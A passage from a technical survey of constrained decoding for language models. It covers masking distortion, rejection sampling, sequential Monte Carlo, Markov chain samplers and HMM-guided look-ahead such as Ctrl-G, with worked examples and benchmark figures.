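1. It goes through the tokens that the model prefers to the next token of the held ending, from the most probable down. For each one, a simple procedure proposes a new ending, and the automaton checks that the ending is valid and short enough.
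2. It writes the first token that passes and holds the new ending from then on. If none passes, it writes the next token of the ending it already has.

Either way, the decoder still holds a valid ending that fits within the token limit. The guarantee therefore holds even if the procedure that proposes endings is unreliable. Zhang tested this by blocking 75% of the new endings. A decoder that had to find a new ending at every step finished 344 of 1,132 sentences, while accepting-path decoding finished all of them.

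With no endings blocked, Zhang compared the method with local masking at two tight limits, using a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. The score is Smatch++, which measures how closely a graph matches the correct one and gives invalid graphs zero:

| Token limit | Valid graphs, local mask | Valid graphs, accepting-path decoding | Smatch++, local mask | Smatch++, accepting-path decoding |
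|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 93.5% | 100% | 86.27 | 91.33 |
| 78 | 96.8% | 100% | 89.28 | 91.72 |

The whole gain came from graphs that the local mask had left unfinished. The scores were nearly the same on graphs that both methods completed. On AMR, another notation for meaning graphs, the gains were 6.4 and 3.2 points.

Zhang also tried two simpler remedies. The first stops the model a fixed number of tokens before the limit and adds an ending. On AMR, where an unfinished graph mostly needs closing brackets, reserving eight tokens worked almost as well as the full method. On the first notation, where an ending could take up to 40 tokens, the best reserve was 16 tokens. It scored 1.5 points lower at the tighter limit and put placeholders into 162 graphs.

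The other remedy lets the model run with a local mask and then goes back to the last point from which a valid ending fits within the token limit. This rollback scored within 0.1 points of accepting-path decoding, but it deleted up to 27 tokens from an output. That is fine for a program that waits for the finished text, but a service that displays or acts on each token as it arrives can't take tokens back, so accepting-path decoding is worth the added complexity there.

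### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a fixed number of blank positions and fill in several at a time, in any order. Masking each position separately doesn't work. If the text must be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but filling both positions independently can produce "..". Dang and Ermon solve this for finite automata in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), using a backward pass much like the one for budget-aware masking. At every step, they combine the automaton with the model's predictions for all positions and sample a complete text that satisfies the constraint. Since the length is fixed from the start, the result always fits. On BFCL-Live, a function-calling benchmark, this raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5%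 and added less than 5% to the running time. Context-free grammars are harder. An earlier method ignored the size of the gaps between filled positions, so it could accept `for (` and `)` with a single blank between them, although a C loop needs at least two semicolons there. In *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues instead fill the gaps with sample tokens and accept a new token only if a parser finds that at least one of the resulting texts can still become valid. This brought syntactic correctness to almost 100% in nearly all of their tests. But their check ignores the maximum length, so a program can still run out of positions before it is complete.

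## How far does enforcement change what the model would have said, and what does it cost to correct?

A decoder that masks dead ends and keeps within its token budget returns only valid text, but it may strongly favour valid texts that the model would rarely have written. A text of two tokens is enough to show this. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the second either makes the text valid or doesn't:

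| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of this first token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the model then writes a valid ending | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a valid text that starts this way | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share of outputs under the target distribution | 9% | 91% |
| Share of outputs under masking | 90% | 10% |

The target distribution keeps the model's valid texts and rescales their probabilities, so it returns A with probability 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%. Masking returns A 90% of the time, because a valid ending exists after both first tokens and the mask therefore leaves the model's first choice unchanged. At the second step, the mask removes the invalid endings, which held 99% of the probability after A, and the valid ending gets all of it. A budget-aware mask gives the same result, since both endings fit the budget.

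### Where the distortion comes from

Call the total probability of the tokens that a mask keeps at one step the allowed mass. Rescaling divides by this number at every step, so the probability of a text under masking is

m(y) = a(y) / (allowed mass at step 1 × allowed mass at step 2 × …)

For A this gives 0.009 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.9, and for B, 0.09 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.1. The texts that gain the most probability are those where the model gave valid continuations the least probability.

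The formula also shows that masking samples exactly from the target if the product of allowed masses is the same for every valid text. Kim and colleagues point out that a required opening meets this condition. The mask forces the same first tokens every time and places no restriction on later tokens. Masking is also exact if only one valid text exists.

Most constraints aren't like that. If a user bans the word "malaria", the target distribution lowers the probability of openings that lead to it, such as Kim and colleagues' example, "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". A mask lets the model write this opening as often as before and blocks only the last word. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which words are limited to five letters. The model can write "The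 Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", but then the word has to end there.

Drawing more samples doesn't help, because each one has the same bias. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a Llama model for SQLite test files, the measured divergence from the target did not change however many masked samples they drew. The size of the bias varies by task. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, found that masked samples were significantly further from the target than corrected ones when the output was a planning goal, a database query or a molecule. But correcting the bias improved accuracy only modestly, and they suspect that masking distorts formal languages less than ordinary prose.

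### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to avoid the distortion is rejection sampling, which leaves the model's probabilities alone and returns the first freely written text that passes the test. To see why the result follows the target exactly, consider a valid text y. The sampler returns y on the first try with probability a(y). It returns y on the second try if the first one failed, which has probability (1 − Z) × a(y), where Z is the acceptance rate. Adding up all the tries gives

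a(y) × (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = a(y) / Z

This is the target distribution. In the example, Z is 0.099, and the sampler needs 1 / 0.099, or about 10 tries on average.

The method needs only the model's texts and a program that can check them, not the model's probabilities. It therefore works with commercial models that developers can reach only through an API, and with any constraint that a program can test.

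Since the number of tries has no upper limit, a developer will usually set one, and what happens to the guarantee then depends on what the decoder does when every try fails. If it returns nothing, it is still sound, and the texts it does return still follow the target, but it no longer always produces an output. If it returns its last attempt anyway, it loses soundness. A third option is to fall back on a masked text, which keeps the output valid and brings some of the distortion back:

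| Maximum number of tries | Chance that all fail | Share of A with a masked fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 9.1% |

Fifty tries are enough here because one text in ten passes. For the SQLite test files, where about one unconstrained sample in 250 passed, all fifty tries would fail 82% of the time.

### Training a model that fails less often

If the model rarely passes, a developer can train a second one that passes more often and apply rejection sampling to that. This is GUARD, the method of Kim and colleagues. They call the trained model a′ and the distribution of its accepted texts g′. The test still makes every output valid, but rejection now gives the target distribution of a′ instead of the original model's, so g′ may differ from g. They prove that a single quantity controls both the difference and the cost:

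KL(g||a′) = KL(g||g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′)

The left side is the divergence between the target and the trained model, which training is meant to reduce. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after rejection, and the second grows with the number of tries. Neither term can be negative, so both must be small when the left side is small.

The two-token example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the trained model writes a valid A text with probability 0.10 and a valid B text with probability 0.76, and the original model, given a prompt such as "start with B", writes them with probabilities 0.001 and 0.989.

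| Model that generates the texts | Acceptance rate | Share of A after rejection | Remaining distortion | Cost term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.099 | 9.1% | 0 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Trained | 0.86 | 11.6% | 0.003 | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| Prompted | 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.323 | 0.010 | 0.333 |

The prompted model has the fewest rejected tries, but it now produces almost no A texts, and rejection can't restore them. The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a proposal is.

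Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real text. In their first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, wrote 30 tokens from scratch, and the text had to contain "amazing". Only 0.23% of its texts did, or one in 435. After training on a budget of 800,000 samples, the acceptance rate was 41.6%, so an output took 2.4 tries on average. After about 1,850 outputs, the tries saved outnumber the samples used in training, though this leaves out the computation needed to update the model's parameters. The model also has to be trained again for each new required word.

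In the second experiment, stories started from two gloomy sentences and had to end with a sentence that an automatic scorer rated strongly positive. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories met this requirement 0.5% of the time, and GUARD raised the rate to 30.6%.

Simple fine-tuning on accepted texts worked less well in both experiments, because a model that rarely passes supplies few examples. Kim and colleagues instead drew samples from the model as it improved, and they used a prompt only at the start, to get enough passing texts to learn from. Using the prompt for the whole job made the outputs much more alike. The table gives their measure of four-word overlap between samples from the same method, where lower means more varied:

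| Method, each followed by rejection | "Amazing" texts | Stories with a positive ending |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (the target itself) | 0.057 | 0.458 |
| Trained model | 0.067 | 0.469 |
| Prompted model | 0.193 | 0.621 |

The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the beginning, while the target and the trained model spread it fairly evenly. Its stories turned cheerful too early. All these texts passed the test, so a satisfaction rate would have shown no difference between the methods.

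### Weighting and resampling

Training isn't necessary if the decoder can undo the mask's distortion as it goes. The formula for masking says how: multiply each text by its product of allowed masses. Sequential Monte Carlo does this with several texts at once, called particles. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to large language models, at a cost that they compare to beam search. Loula and colleagues combine it with masking. Every particle starts with a weight of 1, and the decoder repeats three steps:

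1. It extends each particle by one token, drawn under the mask.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the allowed mass at that step.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the old set, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, and makes the weights equal again.

With ten particles in the example, nine typically start with A and one with B. All the weights stay at 1 after the first step because the mask removed nothing. At the second step, each A particle's weight drops to 0.01 and the B particle's to 0.9. The B particle now has 0.9 of the total weight of 0.99, or 91%, which matches the target. Resampling produces, on average, about nine copies of B and one of A. In a longer text, the copies would then continue differently.

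Loula and colleagues resample only when a few particles hold most of the weight. They measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 1.2, so the ten particles are equivalent to little more than one, and the decoder resamples.

The match with the target was partly luck, however. In about 35% of runs, none of the ten particles starts with B. All the weights are then equally low, and the decoder returns A. Averaging over all possible runs and picking one particle at the end gives:

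| Particles | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 200 | 9.5% |
| Target | 9.1% |

These outputs are all valid, even with a single particle, because the mask enforces validity. Adding particles brings the distribution closer to the target, but the two match only in the limit of infinitely many particles. If the mask is weaker than the constraint, a small set of particles may contain no valid text, which is why local masking left some invalid JSON in the function-calling test by Dang and colleagues. The budget-aware mask removed these failures and also needed fewer particles to bring accuracy close to that of rejection sampling. Guidance from a hidden Markov model reduced the number further.

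Resampling during generation matters because distortions multiply. Importance sampling, the simpler method, weights the texts only once, after they are finished. According to Loula and colleagues, the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the masked distribution. That divergence is 1.8 for one choice between A and B and 18 for ten such choices in a row, and e^18 is about 66 million. A sampler that resamples after each choice handles the choices one at a time. In three of the four tasks Loula and colleagues tested, resampling with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as importance sampling.

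But resampling uses only the particles' current weights. If the problem with A appeared 20 tokens later, the B particle would have no advantage until then, and an earlier round of resampling might have dropped it.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. For example, Loula and colleagues ran unfinished Python programs on a test case and set a particle's weight to zero if its program crashed. Such checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

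A better approximation to the target doesn't help if the target is poor. In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) used sequential Monte Carlo to make Llama-2 write sentences with required words. Every sentence contained them, compared with at most 39% under prompting. But each sentence took about 23 seconds, compared with under two for prompting, and raising the number of particles from 8 to 32 didn't improve the sentences. The model hadn't been instructed to write such sentences, so its own valid sentences were probably poor. Adding an instruction improved them, but they still scored well below those from NeuroLogic with a similar instruction, even though NeuroLogic missed some of the required words.

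Sampling can also do worse than greedy decoding on a task. On one benchmark in *GrammarRL* (2026), full sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles scored 0.236, while greedy decoding scored 0.339. A model trained with reinforcement learning to work under the grammar scored about 0.55 in a single pass. These scores measure answer quality, not closeness to the original model.

### When the mask itself is too slow

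Sequential Monte Carlo needs the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, which the decoder can sum once it has a mask. Engines such as XGrammar compute masks for grammars in microseconds. But if the constraint is an arbitrary program, the decoder has to run it on every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 to build the mask.

Lipkin and colleagues avoid this by applying rejection to single tokens. Their sampler draws a token from the model's probabilities and tests only that one. If it is illegal, the sampler removes it from the pool and draws again. The first legal token drawn has exactly the same distribution as under a full mask. Rejections can never outnumber the illegal tokens, and they are usually very few because a good model's most probable tokens tend to be legal. In tests with complicated text patterns, the sampler typically checked two or three tokens per step.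 A finished text took 0.13 seconds on average, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking.

This leaves the allowed mass unknown. The second part of the method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, estimates it by continuing to draw until a legal token comes up again:

estimate = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first legal one) / (1 + total number of rejections)

Suppose the text starts with A and there are only two possible endings, a valid one with probability 0.01 and an invalid one with 0.99. Three things can happen:

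| Draws | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, then valid; valid again | 0.99 | 0.01 / 2 = 0.005 |
| Valid; then invalid, then valid | 0.0099 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| Valid; valid again | 0.0001 | 1 / 1 = 1 |

The probability-weighted average of the estimates is exactly 0.01, although each individual estimate is wrong. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the average always equals the true value, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to converge to the target.

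The weights also make valid output more likely when the check on unfinished text misses some violations. In a JSON experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the program could detect only some schema violations before a document was complete. Free generation produced a valid document 68% of the time, token-level rejection 78%, and the weighted version with five particles 90%. The weighted version took 10.5 seconds per document, compared with 2.4 for free generation. It still failed 10% of the time, because the sampler can't guarantee a valid output if tokens that pass the check can lead to text with no valid completion.

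### Revising one text repeatedly

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with one text generated under the mask. At each step, their sampler keeps part of the current text, regenerates the rest under the mask, and either accepts the new version or keeps the old one. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a random walk over texts that converges to the target distribution.

In the simplest variant, the sampler regenerates the whole text each time. It accepts the new text with a probability equal to the new text's product of allowed masses divided by the old text's, capped at 1. A move from A to B has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so it is always accepted, while a move from B to A is accepted one time in 90 on average. Z cancels out of the ratio, so running the sampler doesn't require calculating how rare valid texts are.

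Every version is valid, including the first, so a user can stop at any time with a usable text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution moves steadily closer to the target, provided that the sampler sometimes starts over from an empty text. Kim and colleagues had earlier found a Markov chain impractically slow, but each of their proposals took a full round of rejection sampling, while a masked proposal takes only one generation.

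With a similar number of generated texts, the methods do about equally well on the example:

| Method | Share of A, about 10 texts | Share of A, about 50 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 90% | 90% |
| Rejection with a masked fallback | 38% | 9.5% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 39% | 11% |
| Markov chain with restarts | 34% | 9.3% |

They all depend on the model picking B. Rejection even has an advantage, since it can stop at the first valid text.

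That changes when valid texts are rarer. If both endings are a hundred times less likely, a valid one follows A with probability 0.0001 and B with probability 0.009. The target still gives A 9%. Rejection sampling now needs about 1,010 tries on average, and with a limit of 50 it nearly always falls back on masking and returns A 86% of the time. The figures for the other two methods don't change, because the ratio between the weights is still 90. The number of tries rejection sampling needs depends on how rare valid texts are, while the computation needed to correct a mask depends on how much the chance of success varies, in relative terms, between prefixes.

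In tests on program-synthesis problems with bit-vectors, ten steps of the restarting variant cut the estimated divergence to about a fifth of masking's, while variants that kept part of the text cut it to a little under half. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues then used the samplers to write 100 starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by mutating inputs and running them. The distribution matters here because near-identical inputs exercise the same code. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches with inputs from ten-step chains and 28.3% with inputs from masking. The best inputs came from a variant that tended to cut the text where the model was uncertain, even though the restarting variant had come closer to the target distribution on the synthesis problems.

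### Remembering dead ends

A decoder that draws many samples for the same prompt can use the earlier ones to adjust later ones. In 2024, Park, Wang and colleagues proposed this under the name grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, keeps an estimate of each prefix's chance of leading to valid text. The estimates start at 1, so the first sample is an ordinary masked one. After each sample, ASAp lowers the estimates by subtracting the probability of the illegal tokens it found, then multiplies the model's probabilities by the new estimates when drawing the next sample.

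Suppose the first sample in the example starts with A. It shows that only 1% of the probability after A is legal, so ASAp lowers its estimate for A to 0.01. The next sample starts with A with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or 8%, which is close to the target. Once a sample has started with B, both estimates are correct and the distribution is exact.

But suppose the first sample starts with B. ASAp lowers B's estimate to 0.9 and leaves A's at 1, so the probability of A rises from 90% to 91%. This is slightly further from the target, and it stays that way until a sample starts with A. Real texts have far more prefixes, and ASAp has never visited most of them. Every output follows the grammar, but the distribution converges to the target only in the limit. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that convergence can take thousands of samples to begin. On their SQLite task, 100 samples from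 ASAp were further from the target than 100 from masked decoding.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes ASAp as sampling without replacement, because it never repeats a known error. That works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. If there are very many errors, ASAp has to discover them one by one and becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

The record of errors can also grow very large. In a test on a full SQL grammar, *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that a single ASAp sample took about 84 minutes, with 7 to 8 megabytes of extra memory for each token. The paper's method, SHIM, replaces the record with a small correction model trained once in advance. SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds per sample and used under 2 megabytes in total. Like GUARD, it shifts computation from generation to training and learns an approximation.

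### Repairing a free draft

All the mask-based methods build a text from left to right. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) instead starts from a complete draft that the model wrote without the constraint. For every position in the draft, the sampler calculates how probable each token would be if all the other tokens stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent, which is a crude approximation of language but lets it sample exactly from the texts that satisfy the constraint, using a compact diagram of the constraint's logic. In the paper's illustration, a draft that calls someone "full of" a banned word becomes "He's full time employed".

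A repaired text is valid but follows the crude distribution, so the sampler repairs several drafts, weights the results by their probability under the real model, and draws one. Ahmed and colleagues prove that every returned text satisfies the constraint. The distribution again converges to the target only as the number of drafts grows. The published version takes a lot of computation because it scores every text that differs from the draft in one token, which is more than 2.5 million texts for a draft of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000.

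With this method, Llama 3 8B solved all of the test Sudokus, each with ten empty cells. Without constraints, GPT-4o mini solved 45% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 26%. These scores don't measure closeness to the target, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution. Any sampler that always returns a valid grid scores 100%, regardless of how well the model can solve Sudokus.

Their experiment on offensive language is more informative, because many valid texts exist and both methods enforce the same list of banned words. Llama 3 8B wrote several continuations of each toxic prompt, and an automatic scorer judged whether at least one was toxic. At least one was toxic for 38.3% of prompts with no constraint, 32.4% with a mask on the banned words and 28.0% with repaired drafts. A larger model scored the constrained texts as equally natural under both methods. The mask blocked the banned words but still let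 the model start sentences that were leading to them, and those sentences could end in another insult.

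## How can a decoder look ahead so that required words arrive naturally?

A text can satisfy its constraint and still read badly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that must end with "in the park". Guidance, a tool that masks tokens leading to dead ends, wrote a sentence that began with the silhouette of a suspect and ended with "an heavily secured.in the park". Their decoder, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

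Both outputs are valid. The mask didn't change the relative odds of the model's words until the end, when it attached the phrase to a sentence about something else. From the first token, Ctrl-G favoured words that suit a park.

Like FUDGE and NADO, Ctrl-G follows Bayes' rule and multiplies the language model's probability for each next token by the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. FUDGE and NADO estimate this chance. Calculating it exactly for the language model would mean covering about 10^102 continuations with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write. Ctrl-G instead calculates the exact chance for a much simpler model that imitates the language model.

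### A model simple enough to sum over

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each position in the text, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. Each state has its own probabilities for which token to produce and which state comes next. To produce a text, a program picks a starting state, uses that state's probabilities to draw a token and the next state, and repeats from the new state.

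An HMM writes poor text, but once you know its current hidden state, the earlier words don't help predict what it will write next. A program can therefore calculate the chance of meeting the constraint once for each hidden state, instead of once for each possible prefix.

GeLaTo (Zhang et al., 2023) was the first system to guide a language model this way. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32-token texts from GPT-2 Large and trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states on them, drawing 200,000 new samples for each of 40 rounds. Training maximizes the samples' probability under the HMM, which also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model and the HMM. Training doesn't use the constraints, so the same HMM works for all of them.

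Ctrl-G, the 2024 successor, uses an HMM with 32,768 hidden states. For an HMM with h states and a vocabulary of V tokens, *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) counts h² parameters for moving between states, hV for producing tokens and h for the starting state. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Ctrl-G's HMM has about 2 billion parameters. With Qwen3.5's vocabulary of 248,000, the token probabilities alone would take about 8 billion, which is more parameters than many of the models a developer might want to guide have.

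### Calculating the chance

GeLaTo takes constraints as clauses, each requiring at least one of its listed phrases to appear, and does not accept bans. Suppose one clause requires "like working", a second requires "like eating" or "soccer", and the prefix ends in "like". If the next word is "working", only the second clause remains. If it is "eating", only the first remains, and after most other words both do. GeLaTo solves the smaller constraints first and uses those results to solve the larger ones. Any subset of the clauses may remain, so the computation doubles with each added clause.

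Ctrl-G uses a deterministic automaton instead, which can also express bans, lengths and word order. Let V(r, z, s) be the chance that the finished text passes when r tokens are left, the HMM is in state z and the automaton is in state s. Then

V(0, z, s) = 1 if s is accepting, and 0 otherwise

V(r, z, s) = sum over next hidden states z′ of P(z′ given z) × [sum over tokens x of P(x given z′) × V(r − 1, z′, s′)]

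where s′ is the automaton state that x leads to from s. In other words, each chance is a weighted average of the chances one token later. The program fills in the table backward from the end, as for a budget-aware mask, but with probabilities in place of "yes" and "no".

Here is a small example. The text is three tokens long and must contain "snow". The automaton has two states, "not yet" and "seen", and only "seen" is accepting. The HMM also has two states. It starts in either with equal probability, stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, and draws its words from this table:

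| | dogs | love | bark | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM state 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| HMM state 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Once the text contains "snow", the chance of passing is 1. Before that, the recurrence gives:

| Tokens left | Chance from HMM state 1 | Chance from HMM state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.098 |

With one token left, an HMM in state 1 stays there with probability 0.9 and then produces "snow" with probability 0.4, so the chance of producing "snow" is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. From state 2, it must first switch to state 1, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. With two tokens left, the HMM can also miss "snow" on the next token and produce it on the last one. From state 1, this gives 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.36) + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.558.

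Suppose the language model has written "Dogs". Both HMM states produce that word equally often, so it reveals nothing about the hidden state. The word "love" would be more informative, because state 1 produces it three times as often as state 2. After "love", the HMM is in state 1 with probability 0.75, and the chance that "snow" comes next is 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. After "bark", the probability of state 1 is only 0.2, and the chance is 0.104. The decoder multiplies these chances by the language model's probabilities and rescales the products:

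| Second token | Model's probability | Chance of passing | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bark | 0.65 | 0.104 | 0.068 | 39% |
| love | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.092 | 54% |
| snow | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 6% |
| dogs | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 1% |

A mask would have left "bark" at 65%, because "snow" can still follow it. With the look-ahead, "love" becomes the most probable word. If the text still lacks "snow" when the decoder reaches the third token, every other word has zero probability, so the decoder writes "snow".

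The table of chances depends on the constraint and the length but not on the text, so the program can fill it in before decoding starts. For n tokens, an automaton with m edges and an HMM with h states, the time grows in proportion to n × m × h². Zhang and colleagues found that the time per token rose roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton. The time that guidance added to each token didn't depend on the length of the text.

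### Why a poor HMM doesn't break the guarantee

In the example, the decoder picks "bark" 39% of the time and then has to write "Dogs bark snow", because the toy HMM greatly overestimates how often "snow" follows "bark". Suppose the language model itself would write "snow" with probability 0.001 after "Dogs bark" and 0.2 after "Dogs love". If the decoder used these probabilities instead of the HMM's estimates, it would pick "bark" less than 1% of the time. But even with the bad estimates, every text contains "snow".

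The guarantee comes from the exact zeros in the table and doesn't depend on how well the HMM imitates the language model. When no tokens are left to generate, the chance of meeting the constraint is 1 or 0, and only the automaton determines which. The last token therefore has a positive weight only if the finished text meets the constraint.

The rest of the table keeps the decoder from getting stuck, much as a budget-aware mask does. Each chance is an average of the chances one token later, so if it is positive, at least one next token also has a positive chance.

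Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing every positive probability with 1 turns Ctrl-G into purely logical masking. The HMM's probabilities only affect which valid text the decoder writes, but they matter a lot for that choice. When Zhang and colleagues ran GeLaTo with HMMs saved at different stages of training, the BLEU score rose as the HMM fit the language model better.

The formula changes if the language model was fine-tuned to write sentences from keywords in its prompt. Such a model already favours the required words, so multiplying by the HMM's chance would count the constraint twice. GeLaTo then uses a weighted geometric mean:

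(HMM's probability of the token, given the prefix and the constraint)^w × (model's probability of the token)^(1 − w)

The main tests used a weight w of 0.3, and any value from 0.1 to 0.8 gave better BLEU scores than earlier methods. This version keeps the guarantee because zero raised to a positive power is still zero.

### What the guarantee assumes

The HMM must not rule out a token that the constraint needs. Fitting by maximum likelihood gives zero probability to any token that never appears in the samples. If a user then requires that token, the table assigns zero probability to the whole request, even though the language model could produce the token. A developer can prevent this by giving every token a small positive probability in every hidden state.

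Compressing the HMM can bring the problem back by rounding small probabilities to zero. In *Norm-Q*, Gao and Yang (2025) stored an HMM with 4,096 states using 8 bits per number with no loss on a constrained-generation task, and using 3 bits with a loss they considered acceptable. A developer using so few bits should check for these zeros.

As with a budget-aware mask, a valid text must also fit within the maximum length, which GeLaTo and Ctrl-G fix in advance.

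Computer arithmetic can also create false zeros. Suppose the text must end with a particular 12-token phrase, and the HMM gives each token a probability of one in 10,000. The phrase then has a probability of 10^−48, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit floating point. Storing logarithms or rescaling the probabilities at each step avoids this.

In GeLaTo, the beginning of one required phrase also can't be the end of another. Requiring both "hot dog" and "dog sled" breaks this rule because they can share the word "dog", as in "hot dog sled". Ctrl-G builds its automata with standard string-matching algorithms that handle such overlaps.

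An excluded token, too short a length limit or a rounding error can leave the decoder without an output. None of these can make Ctrl-G return invalid text, as long as the program stops when every token has zero weight.

### Results on CommonGen

On CommonGen, both GeLaTo and Ctrl-G satisfied the constraint every time. GeLaTo scored 29.0 BLEU-4 and Ctrl-G scored 31.5, compared with 28.6 for NeuroLogic A\*esque. All three used a GPT-2 Large that had not been trained to write from keywords. With a model that had, GeLaTo scored 34.1.

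Ctrl-G probably outperforms GeLaTo because its HMM has eight times as many states. Ctrl-G's algorithm runs more efficiently on a GPU, which makes an HMM of that size practical. Zhang and colleagues also tested Ctrl-G with more than five concepts, and it still satisfied every constraint while the quality stayed high.

With a beam size of 16, GeLaTo took about 14 seconds to generate a sentence with three concepts and 39 seconds for one with five, while A\*esque took minutes.

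Look-ahead also helps when the required text is much longer than a few keywords. In one test, the decoder had to fill gaps in short stories while keeping all the remaining fragments in their original order. Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G, running on a GPT-2 Small without training for this task, with a model trained for it. When 13% of the text was missing, the two were nearly equal, at 85.4 and 85.2 BLEU-4. When 40% was missing, Ctrl-G scored 57.2 and the trained model 53.8. The trained model's training stories had about 15% missing, which may explain why it did worse when more was missing.

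### The 2024 comparison with GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues also tested Ctrl-G as a writing assistant. They combined TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with an HMM of about 2 billion parameters fitted to 5 million samples. The system had to continue a story or insert a passage into one. Depending on the test, the new text had to include one to three given phrases, stay within a range of lengths, or both.

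For insertions, TULU2-7B received only the text before the gap. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so the HMM steered the passage toward it, just as it steers a sentence toward "in the park".

Three people rated each passage from 1 to 5 without knowing what the constraints were:

| | Continuation, GPT-4 | Continuation, Ctrl-G | Insertion, GPT-4 | Insertion, Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
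| Quality without constraints | 4.48 | 4.13 | 3.79 | 3.77 |
| Quality with phrases and length | 4.26 | 3.96 | 3.10 | 3.59 |
| Constraint satisfied, average | 57% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Satisfied and rated above 3, average | 56% | 92% | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4, a much larger model, wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G in every setting. For insertions, the two models were about equal without constraints, and Ctrl-G was better with them. Zhang and colleagues report that Ctrl-G's satisfaction rate was more than 30% higher than GPT-4's. In the table, the difference is 36 percentage points for continuations and 55 for insertions.

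In these figures, a small model with guidance beat GPT-4, a much larger model that had only instructions. The result is mainly of historical interest, because newer models follow instructions about keywords and lengths far more reliably and the gap would probably be smaller today.

Ctrl-G was also tested on school mathematics in a smaller experiment. In 293 of 1,319 problems, TULU2-7B had failed to use all the numbers in the question. Requiring those numbers in its reasoning raised its accuracy on the 293 problems from 24.9% to 28.3%, using a majority vote over 16 answers, a gain of only about ten correct answers.

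### Giving the HMM more context

An HMM's main weakness is that it retains little of the prefix. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* illustrates this with the prefix "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" less likely as the next word, but a standard HMM's predictions hardly change.

The paper also proves a limit on how much information an HMM can retain. An HMM carries information forward only through its hidden state, and with 32,768 possible states, that is at most 15 bits. Doubling the number of states adds only one bit but quadruples the size of the transition table.

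Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) makes better use of those bits. To predict the next token, the language model has already converted the prefix into a long list of numbers. LTLA trains a small additional layer that takes those numbers as input and estimates which hidden state the HMM should be in. The HMM then calculates the chance of success as before. Since the HMM's probabilities never change, the program can still fill in the table in advance, and the exact zeros remain. To compare candidate tokens, the program runs the additional layer once and then moves the HMM forward one step for each candidate.

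LTLA reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. The gain is smaller for tokens further ahead, because the HMM still predicts those by itself.

On CommonGen, LTLA scored 32.1 BLEU-4, compared with 29.0 for a standard HMM, and both satisfied every constraint. The standard HMM's scores match GeLaTo's published results. Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5 with a larger HMM, so LTLA improves on the best earlier result by only 0.6 points.

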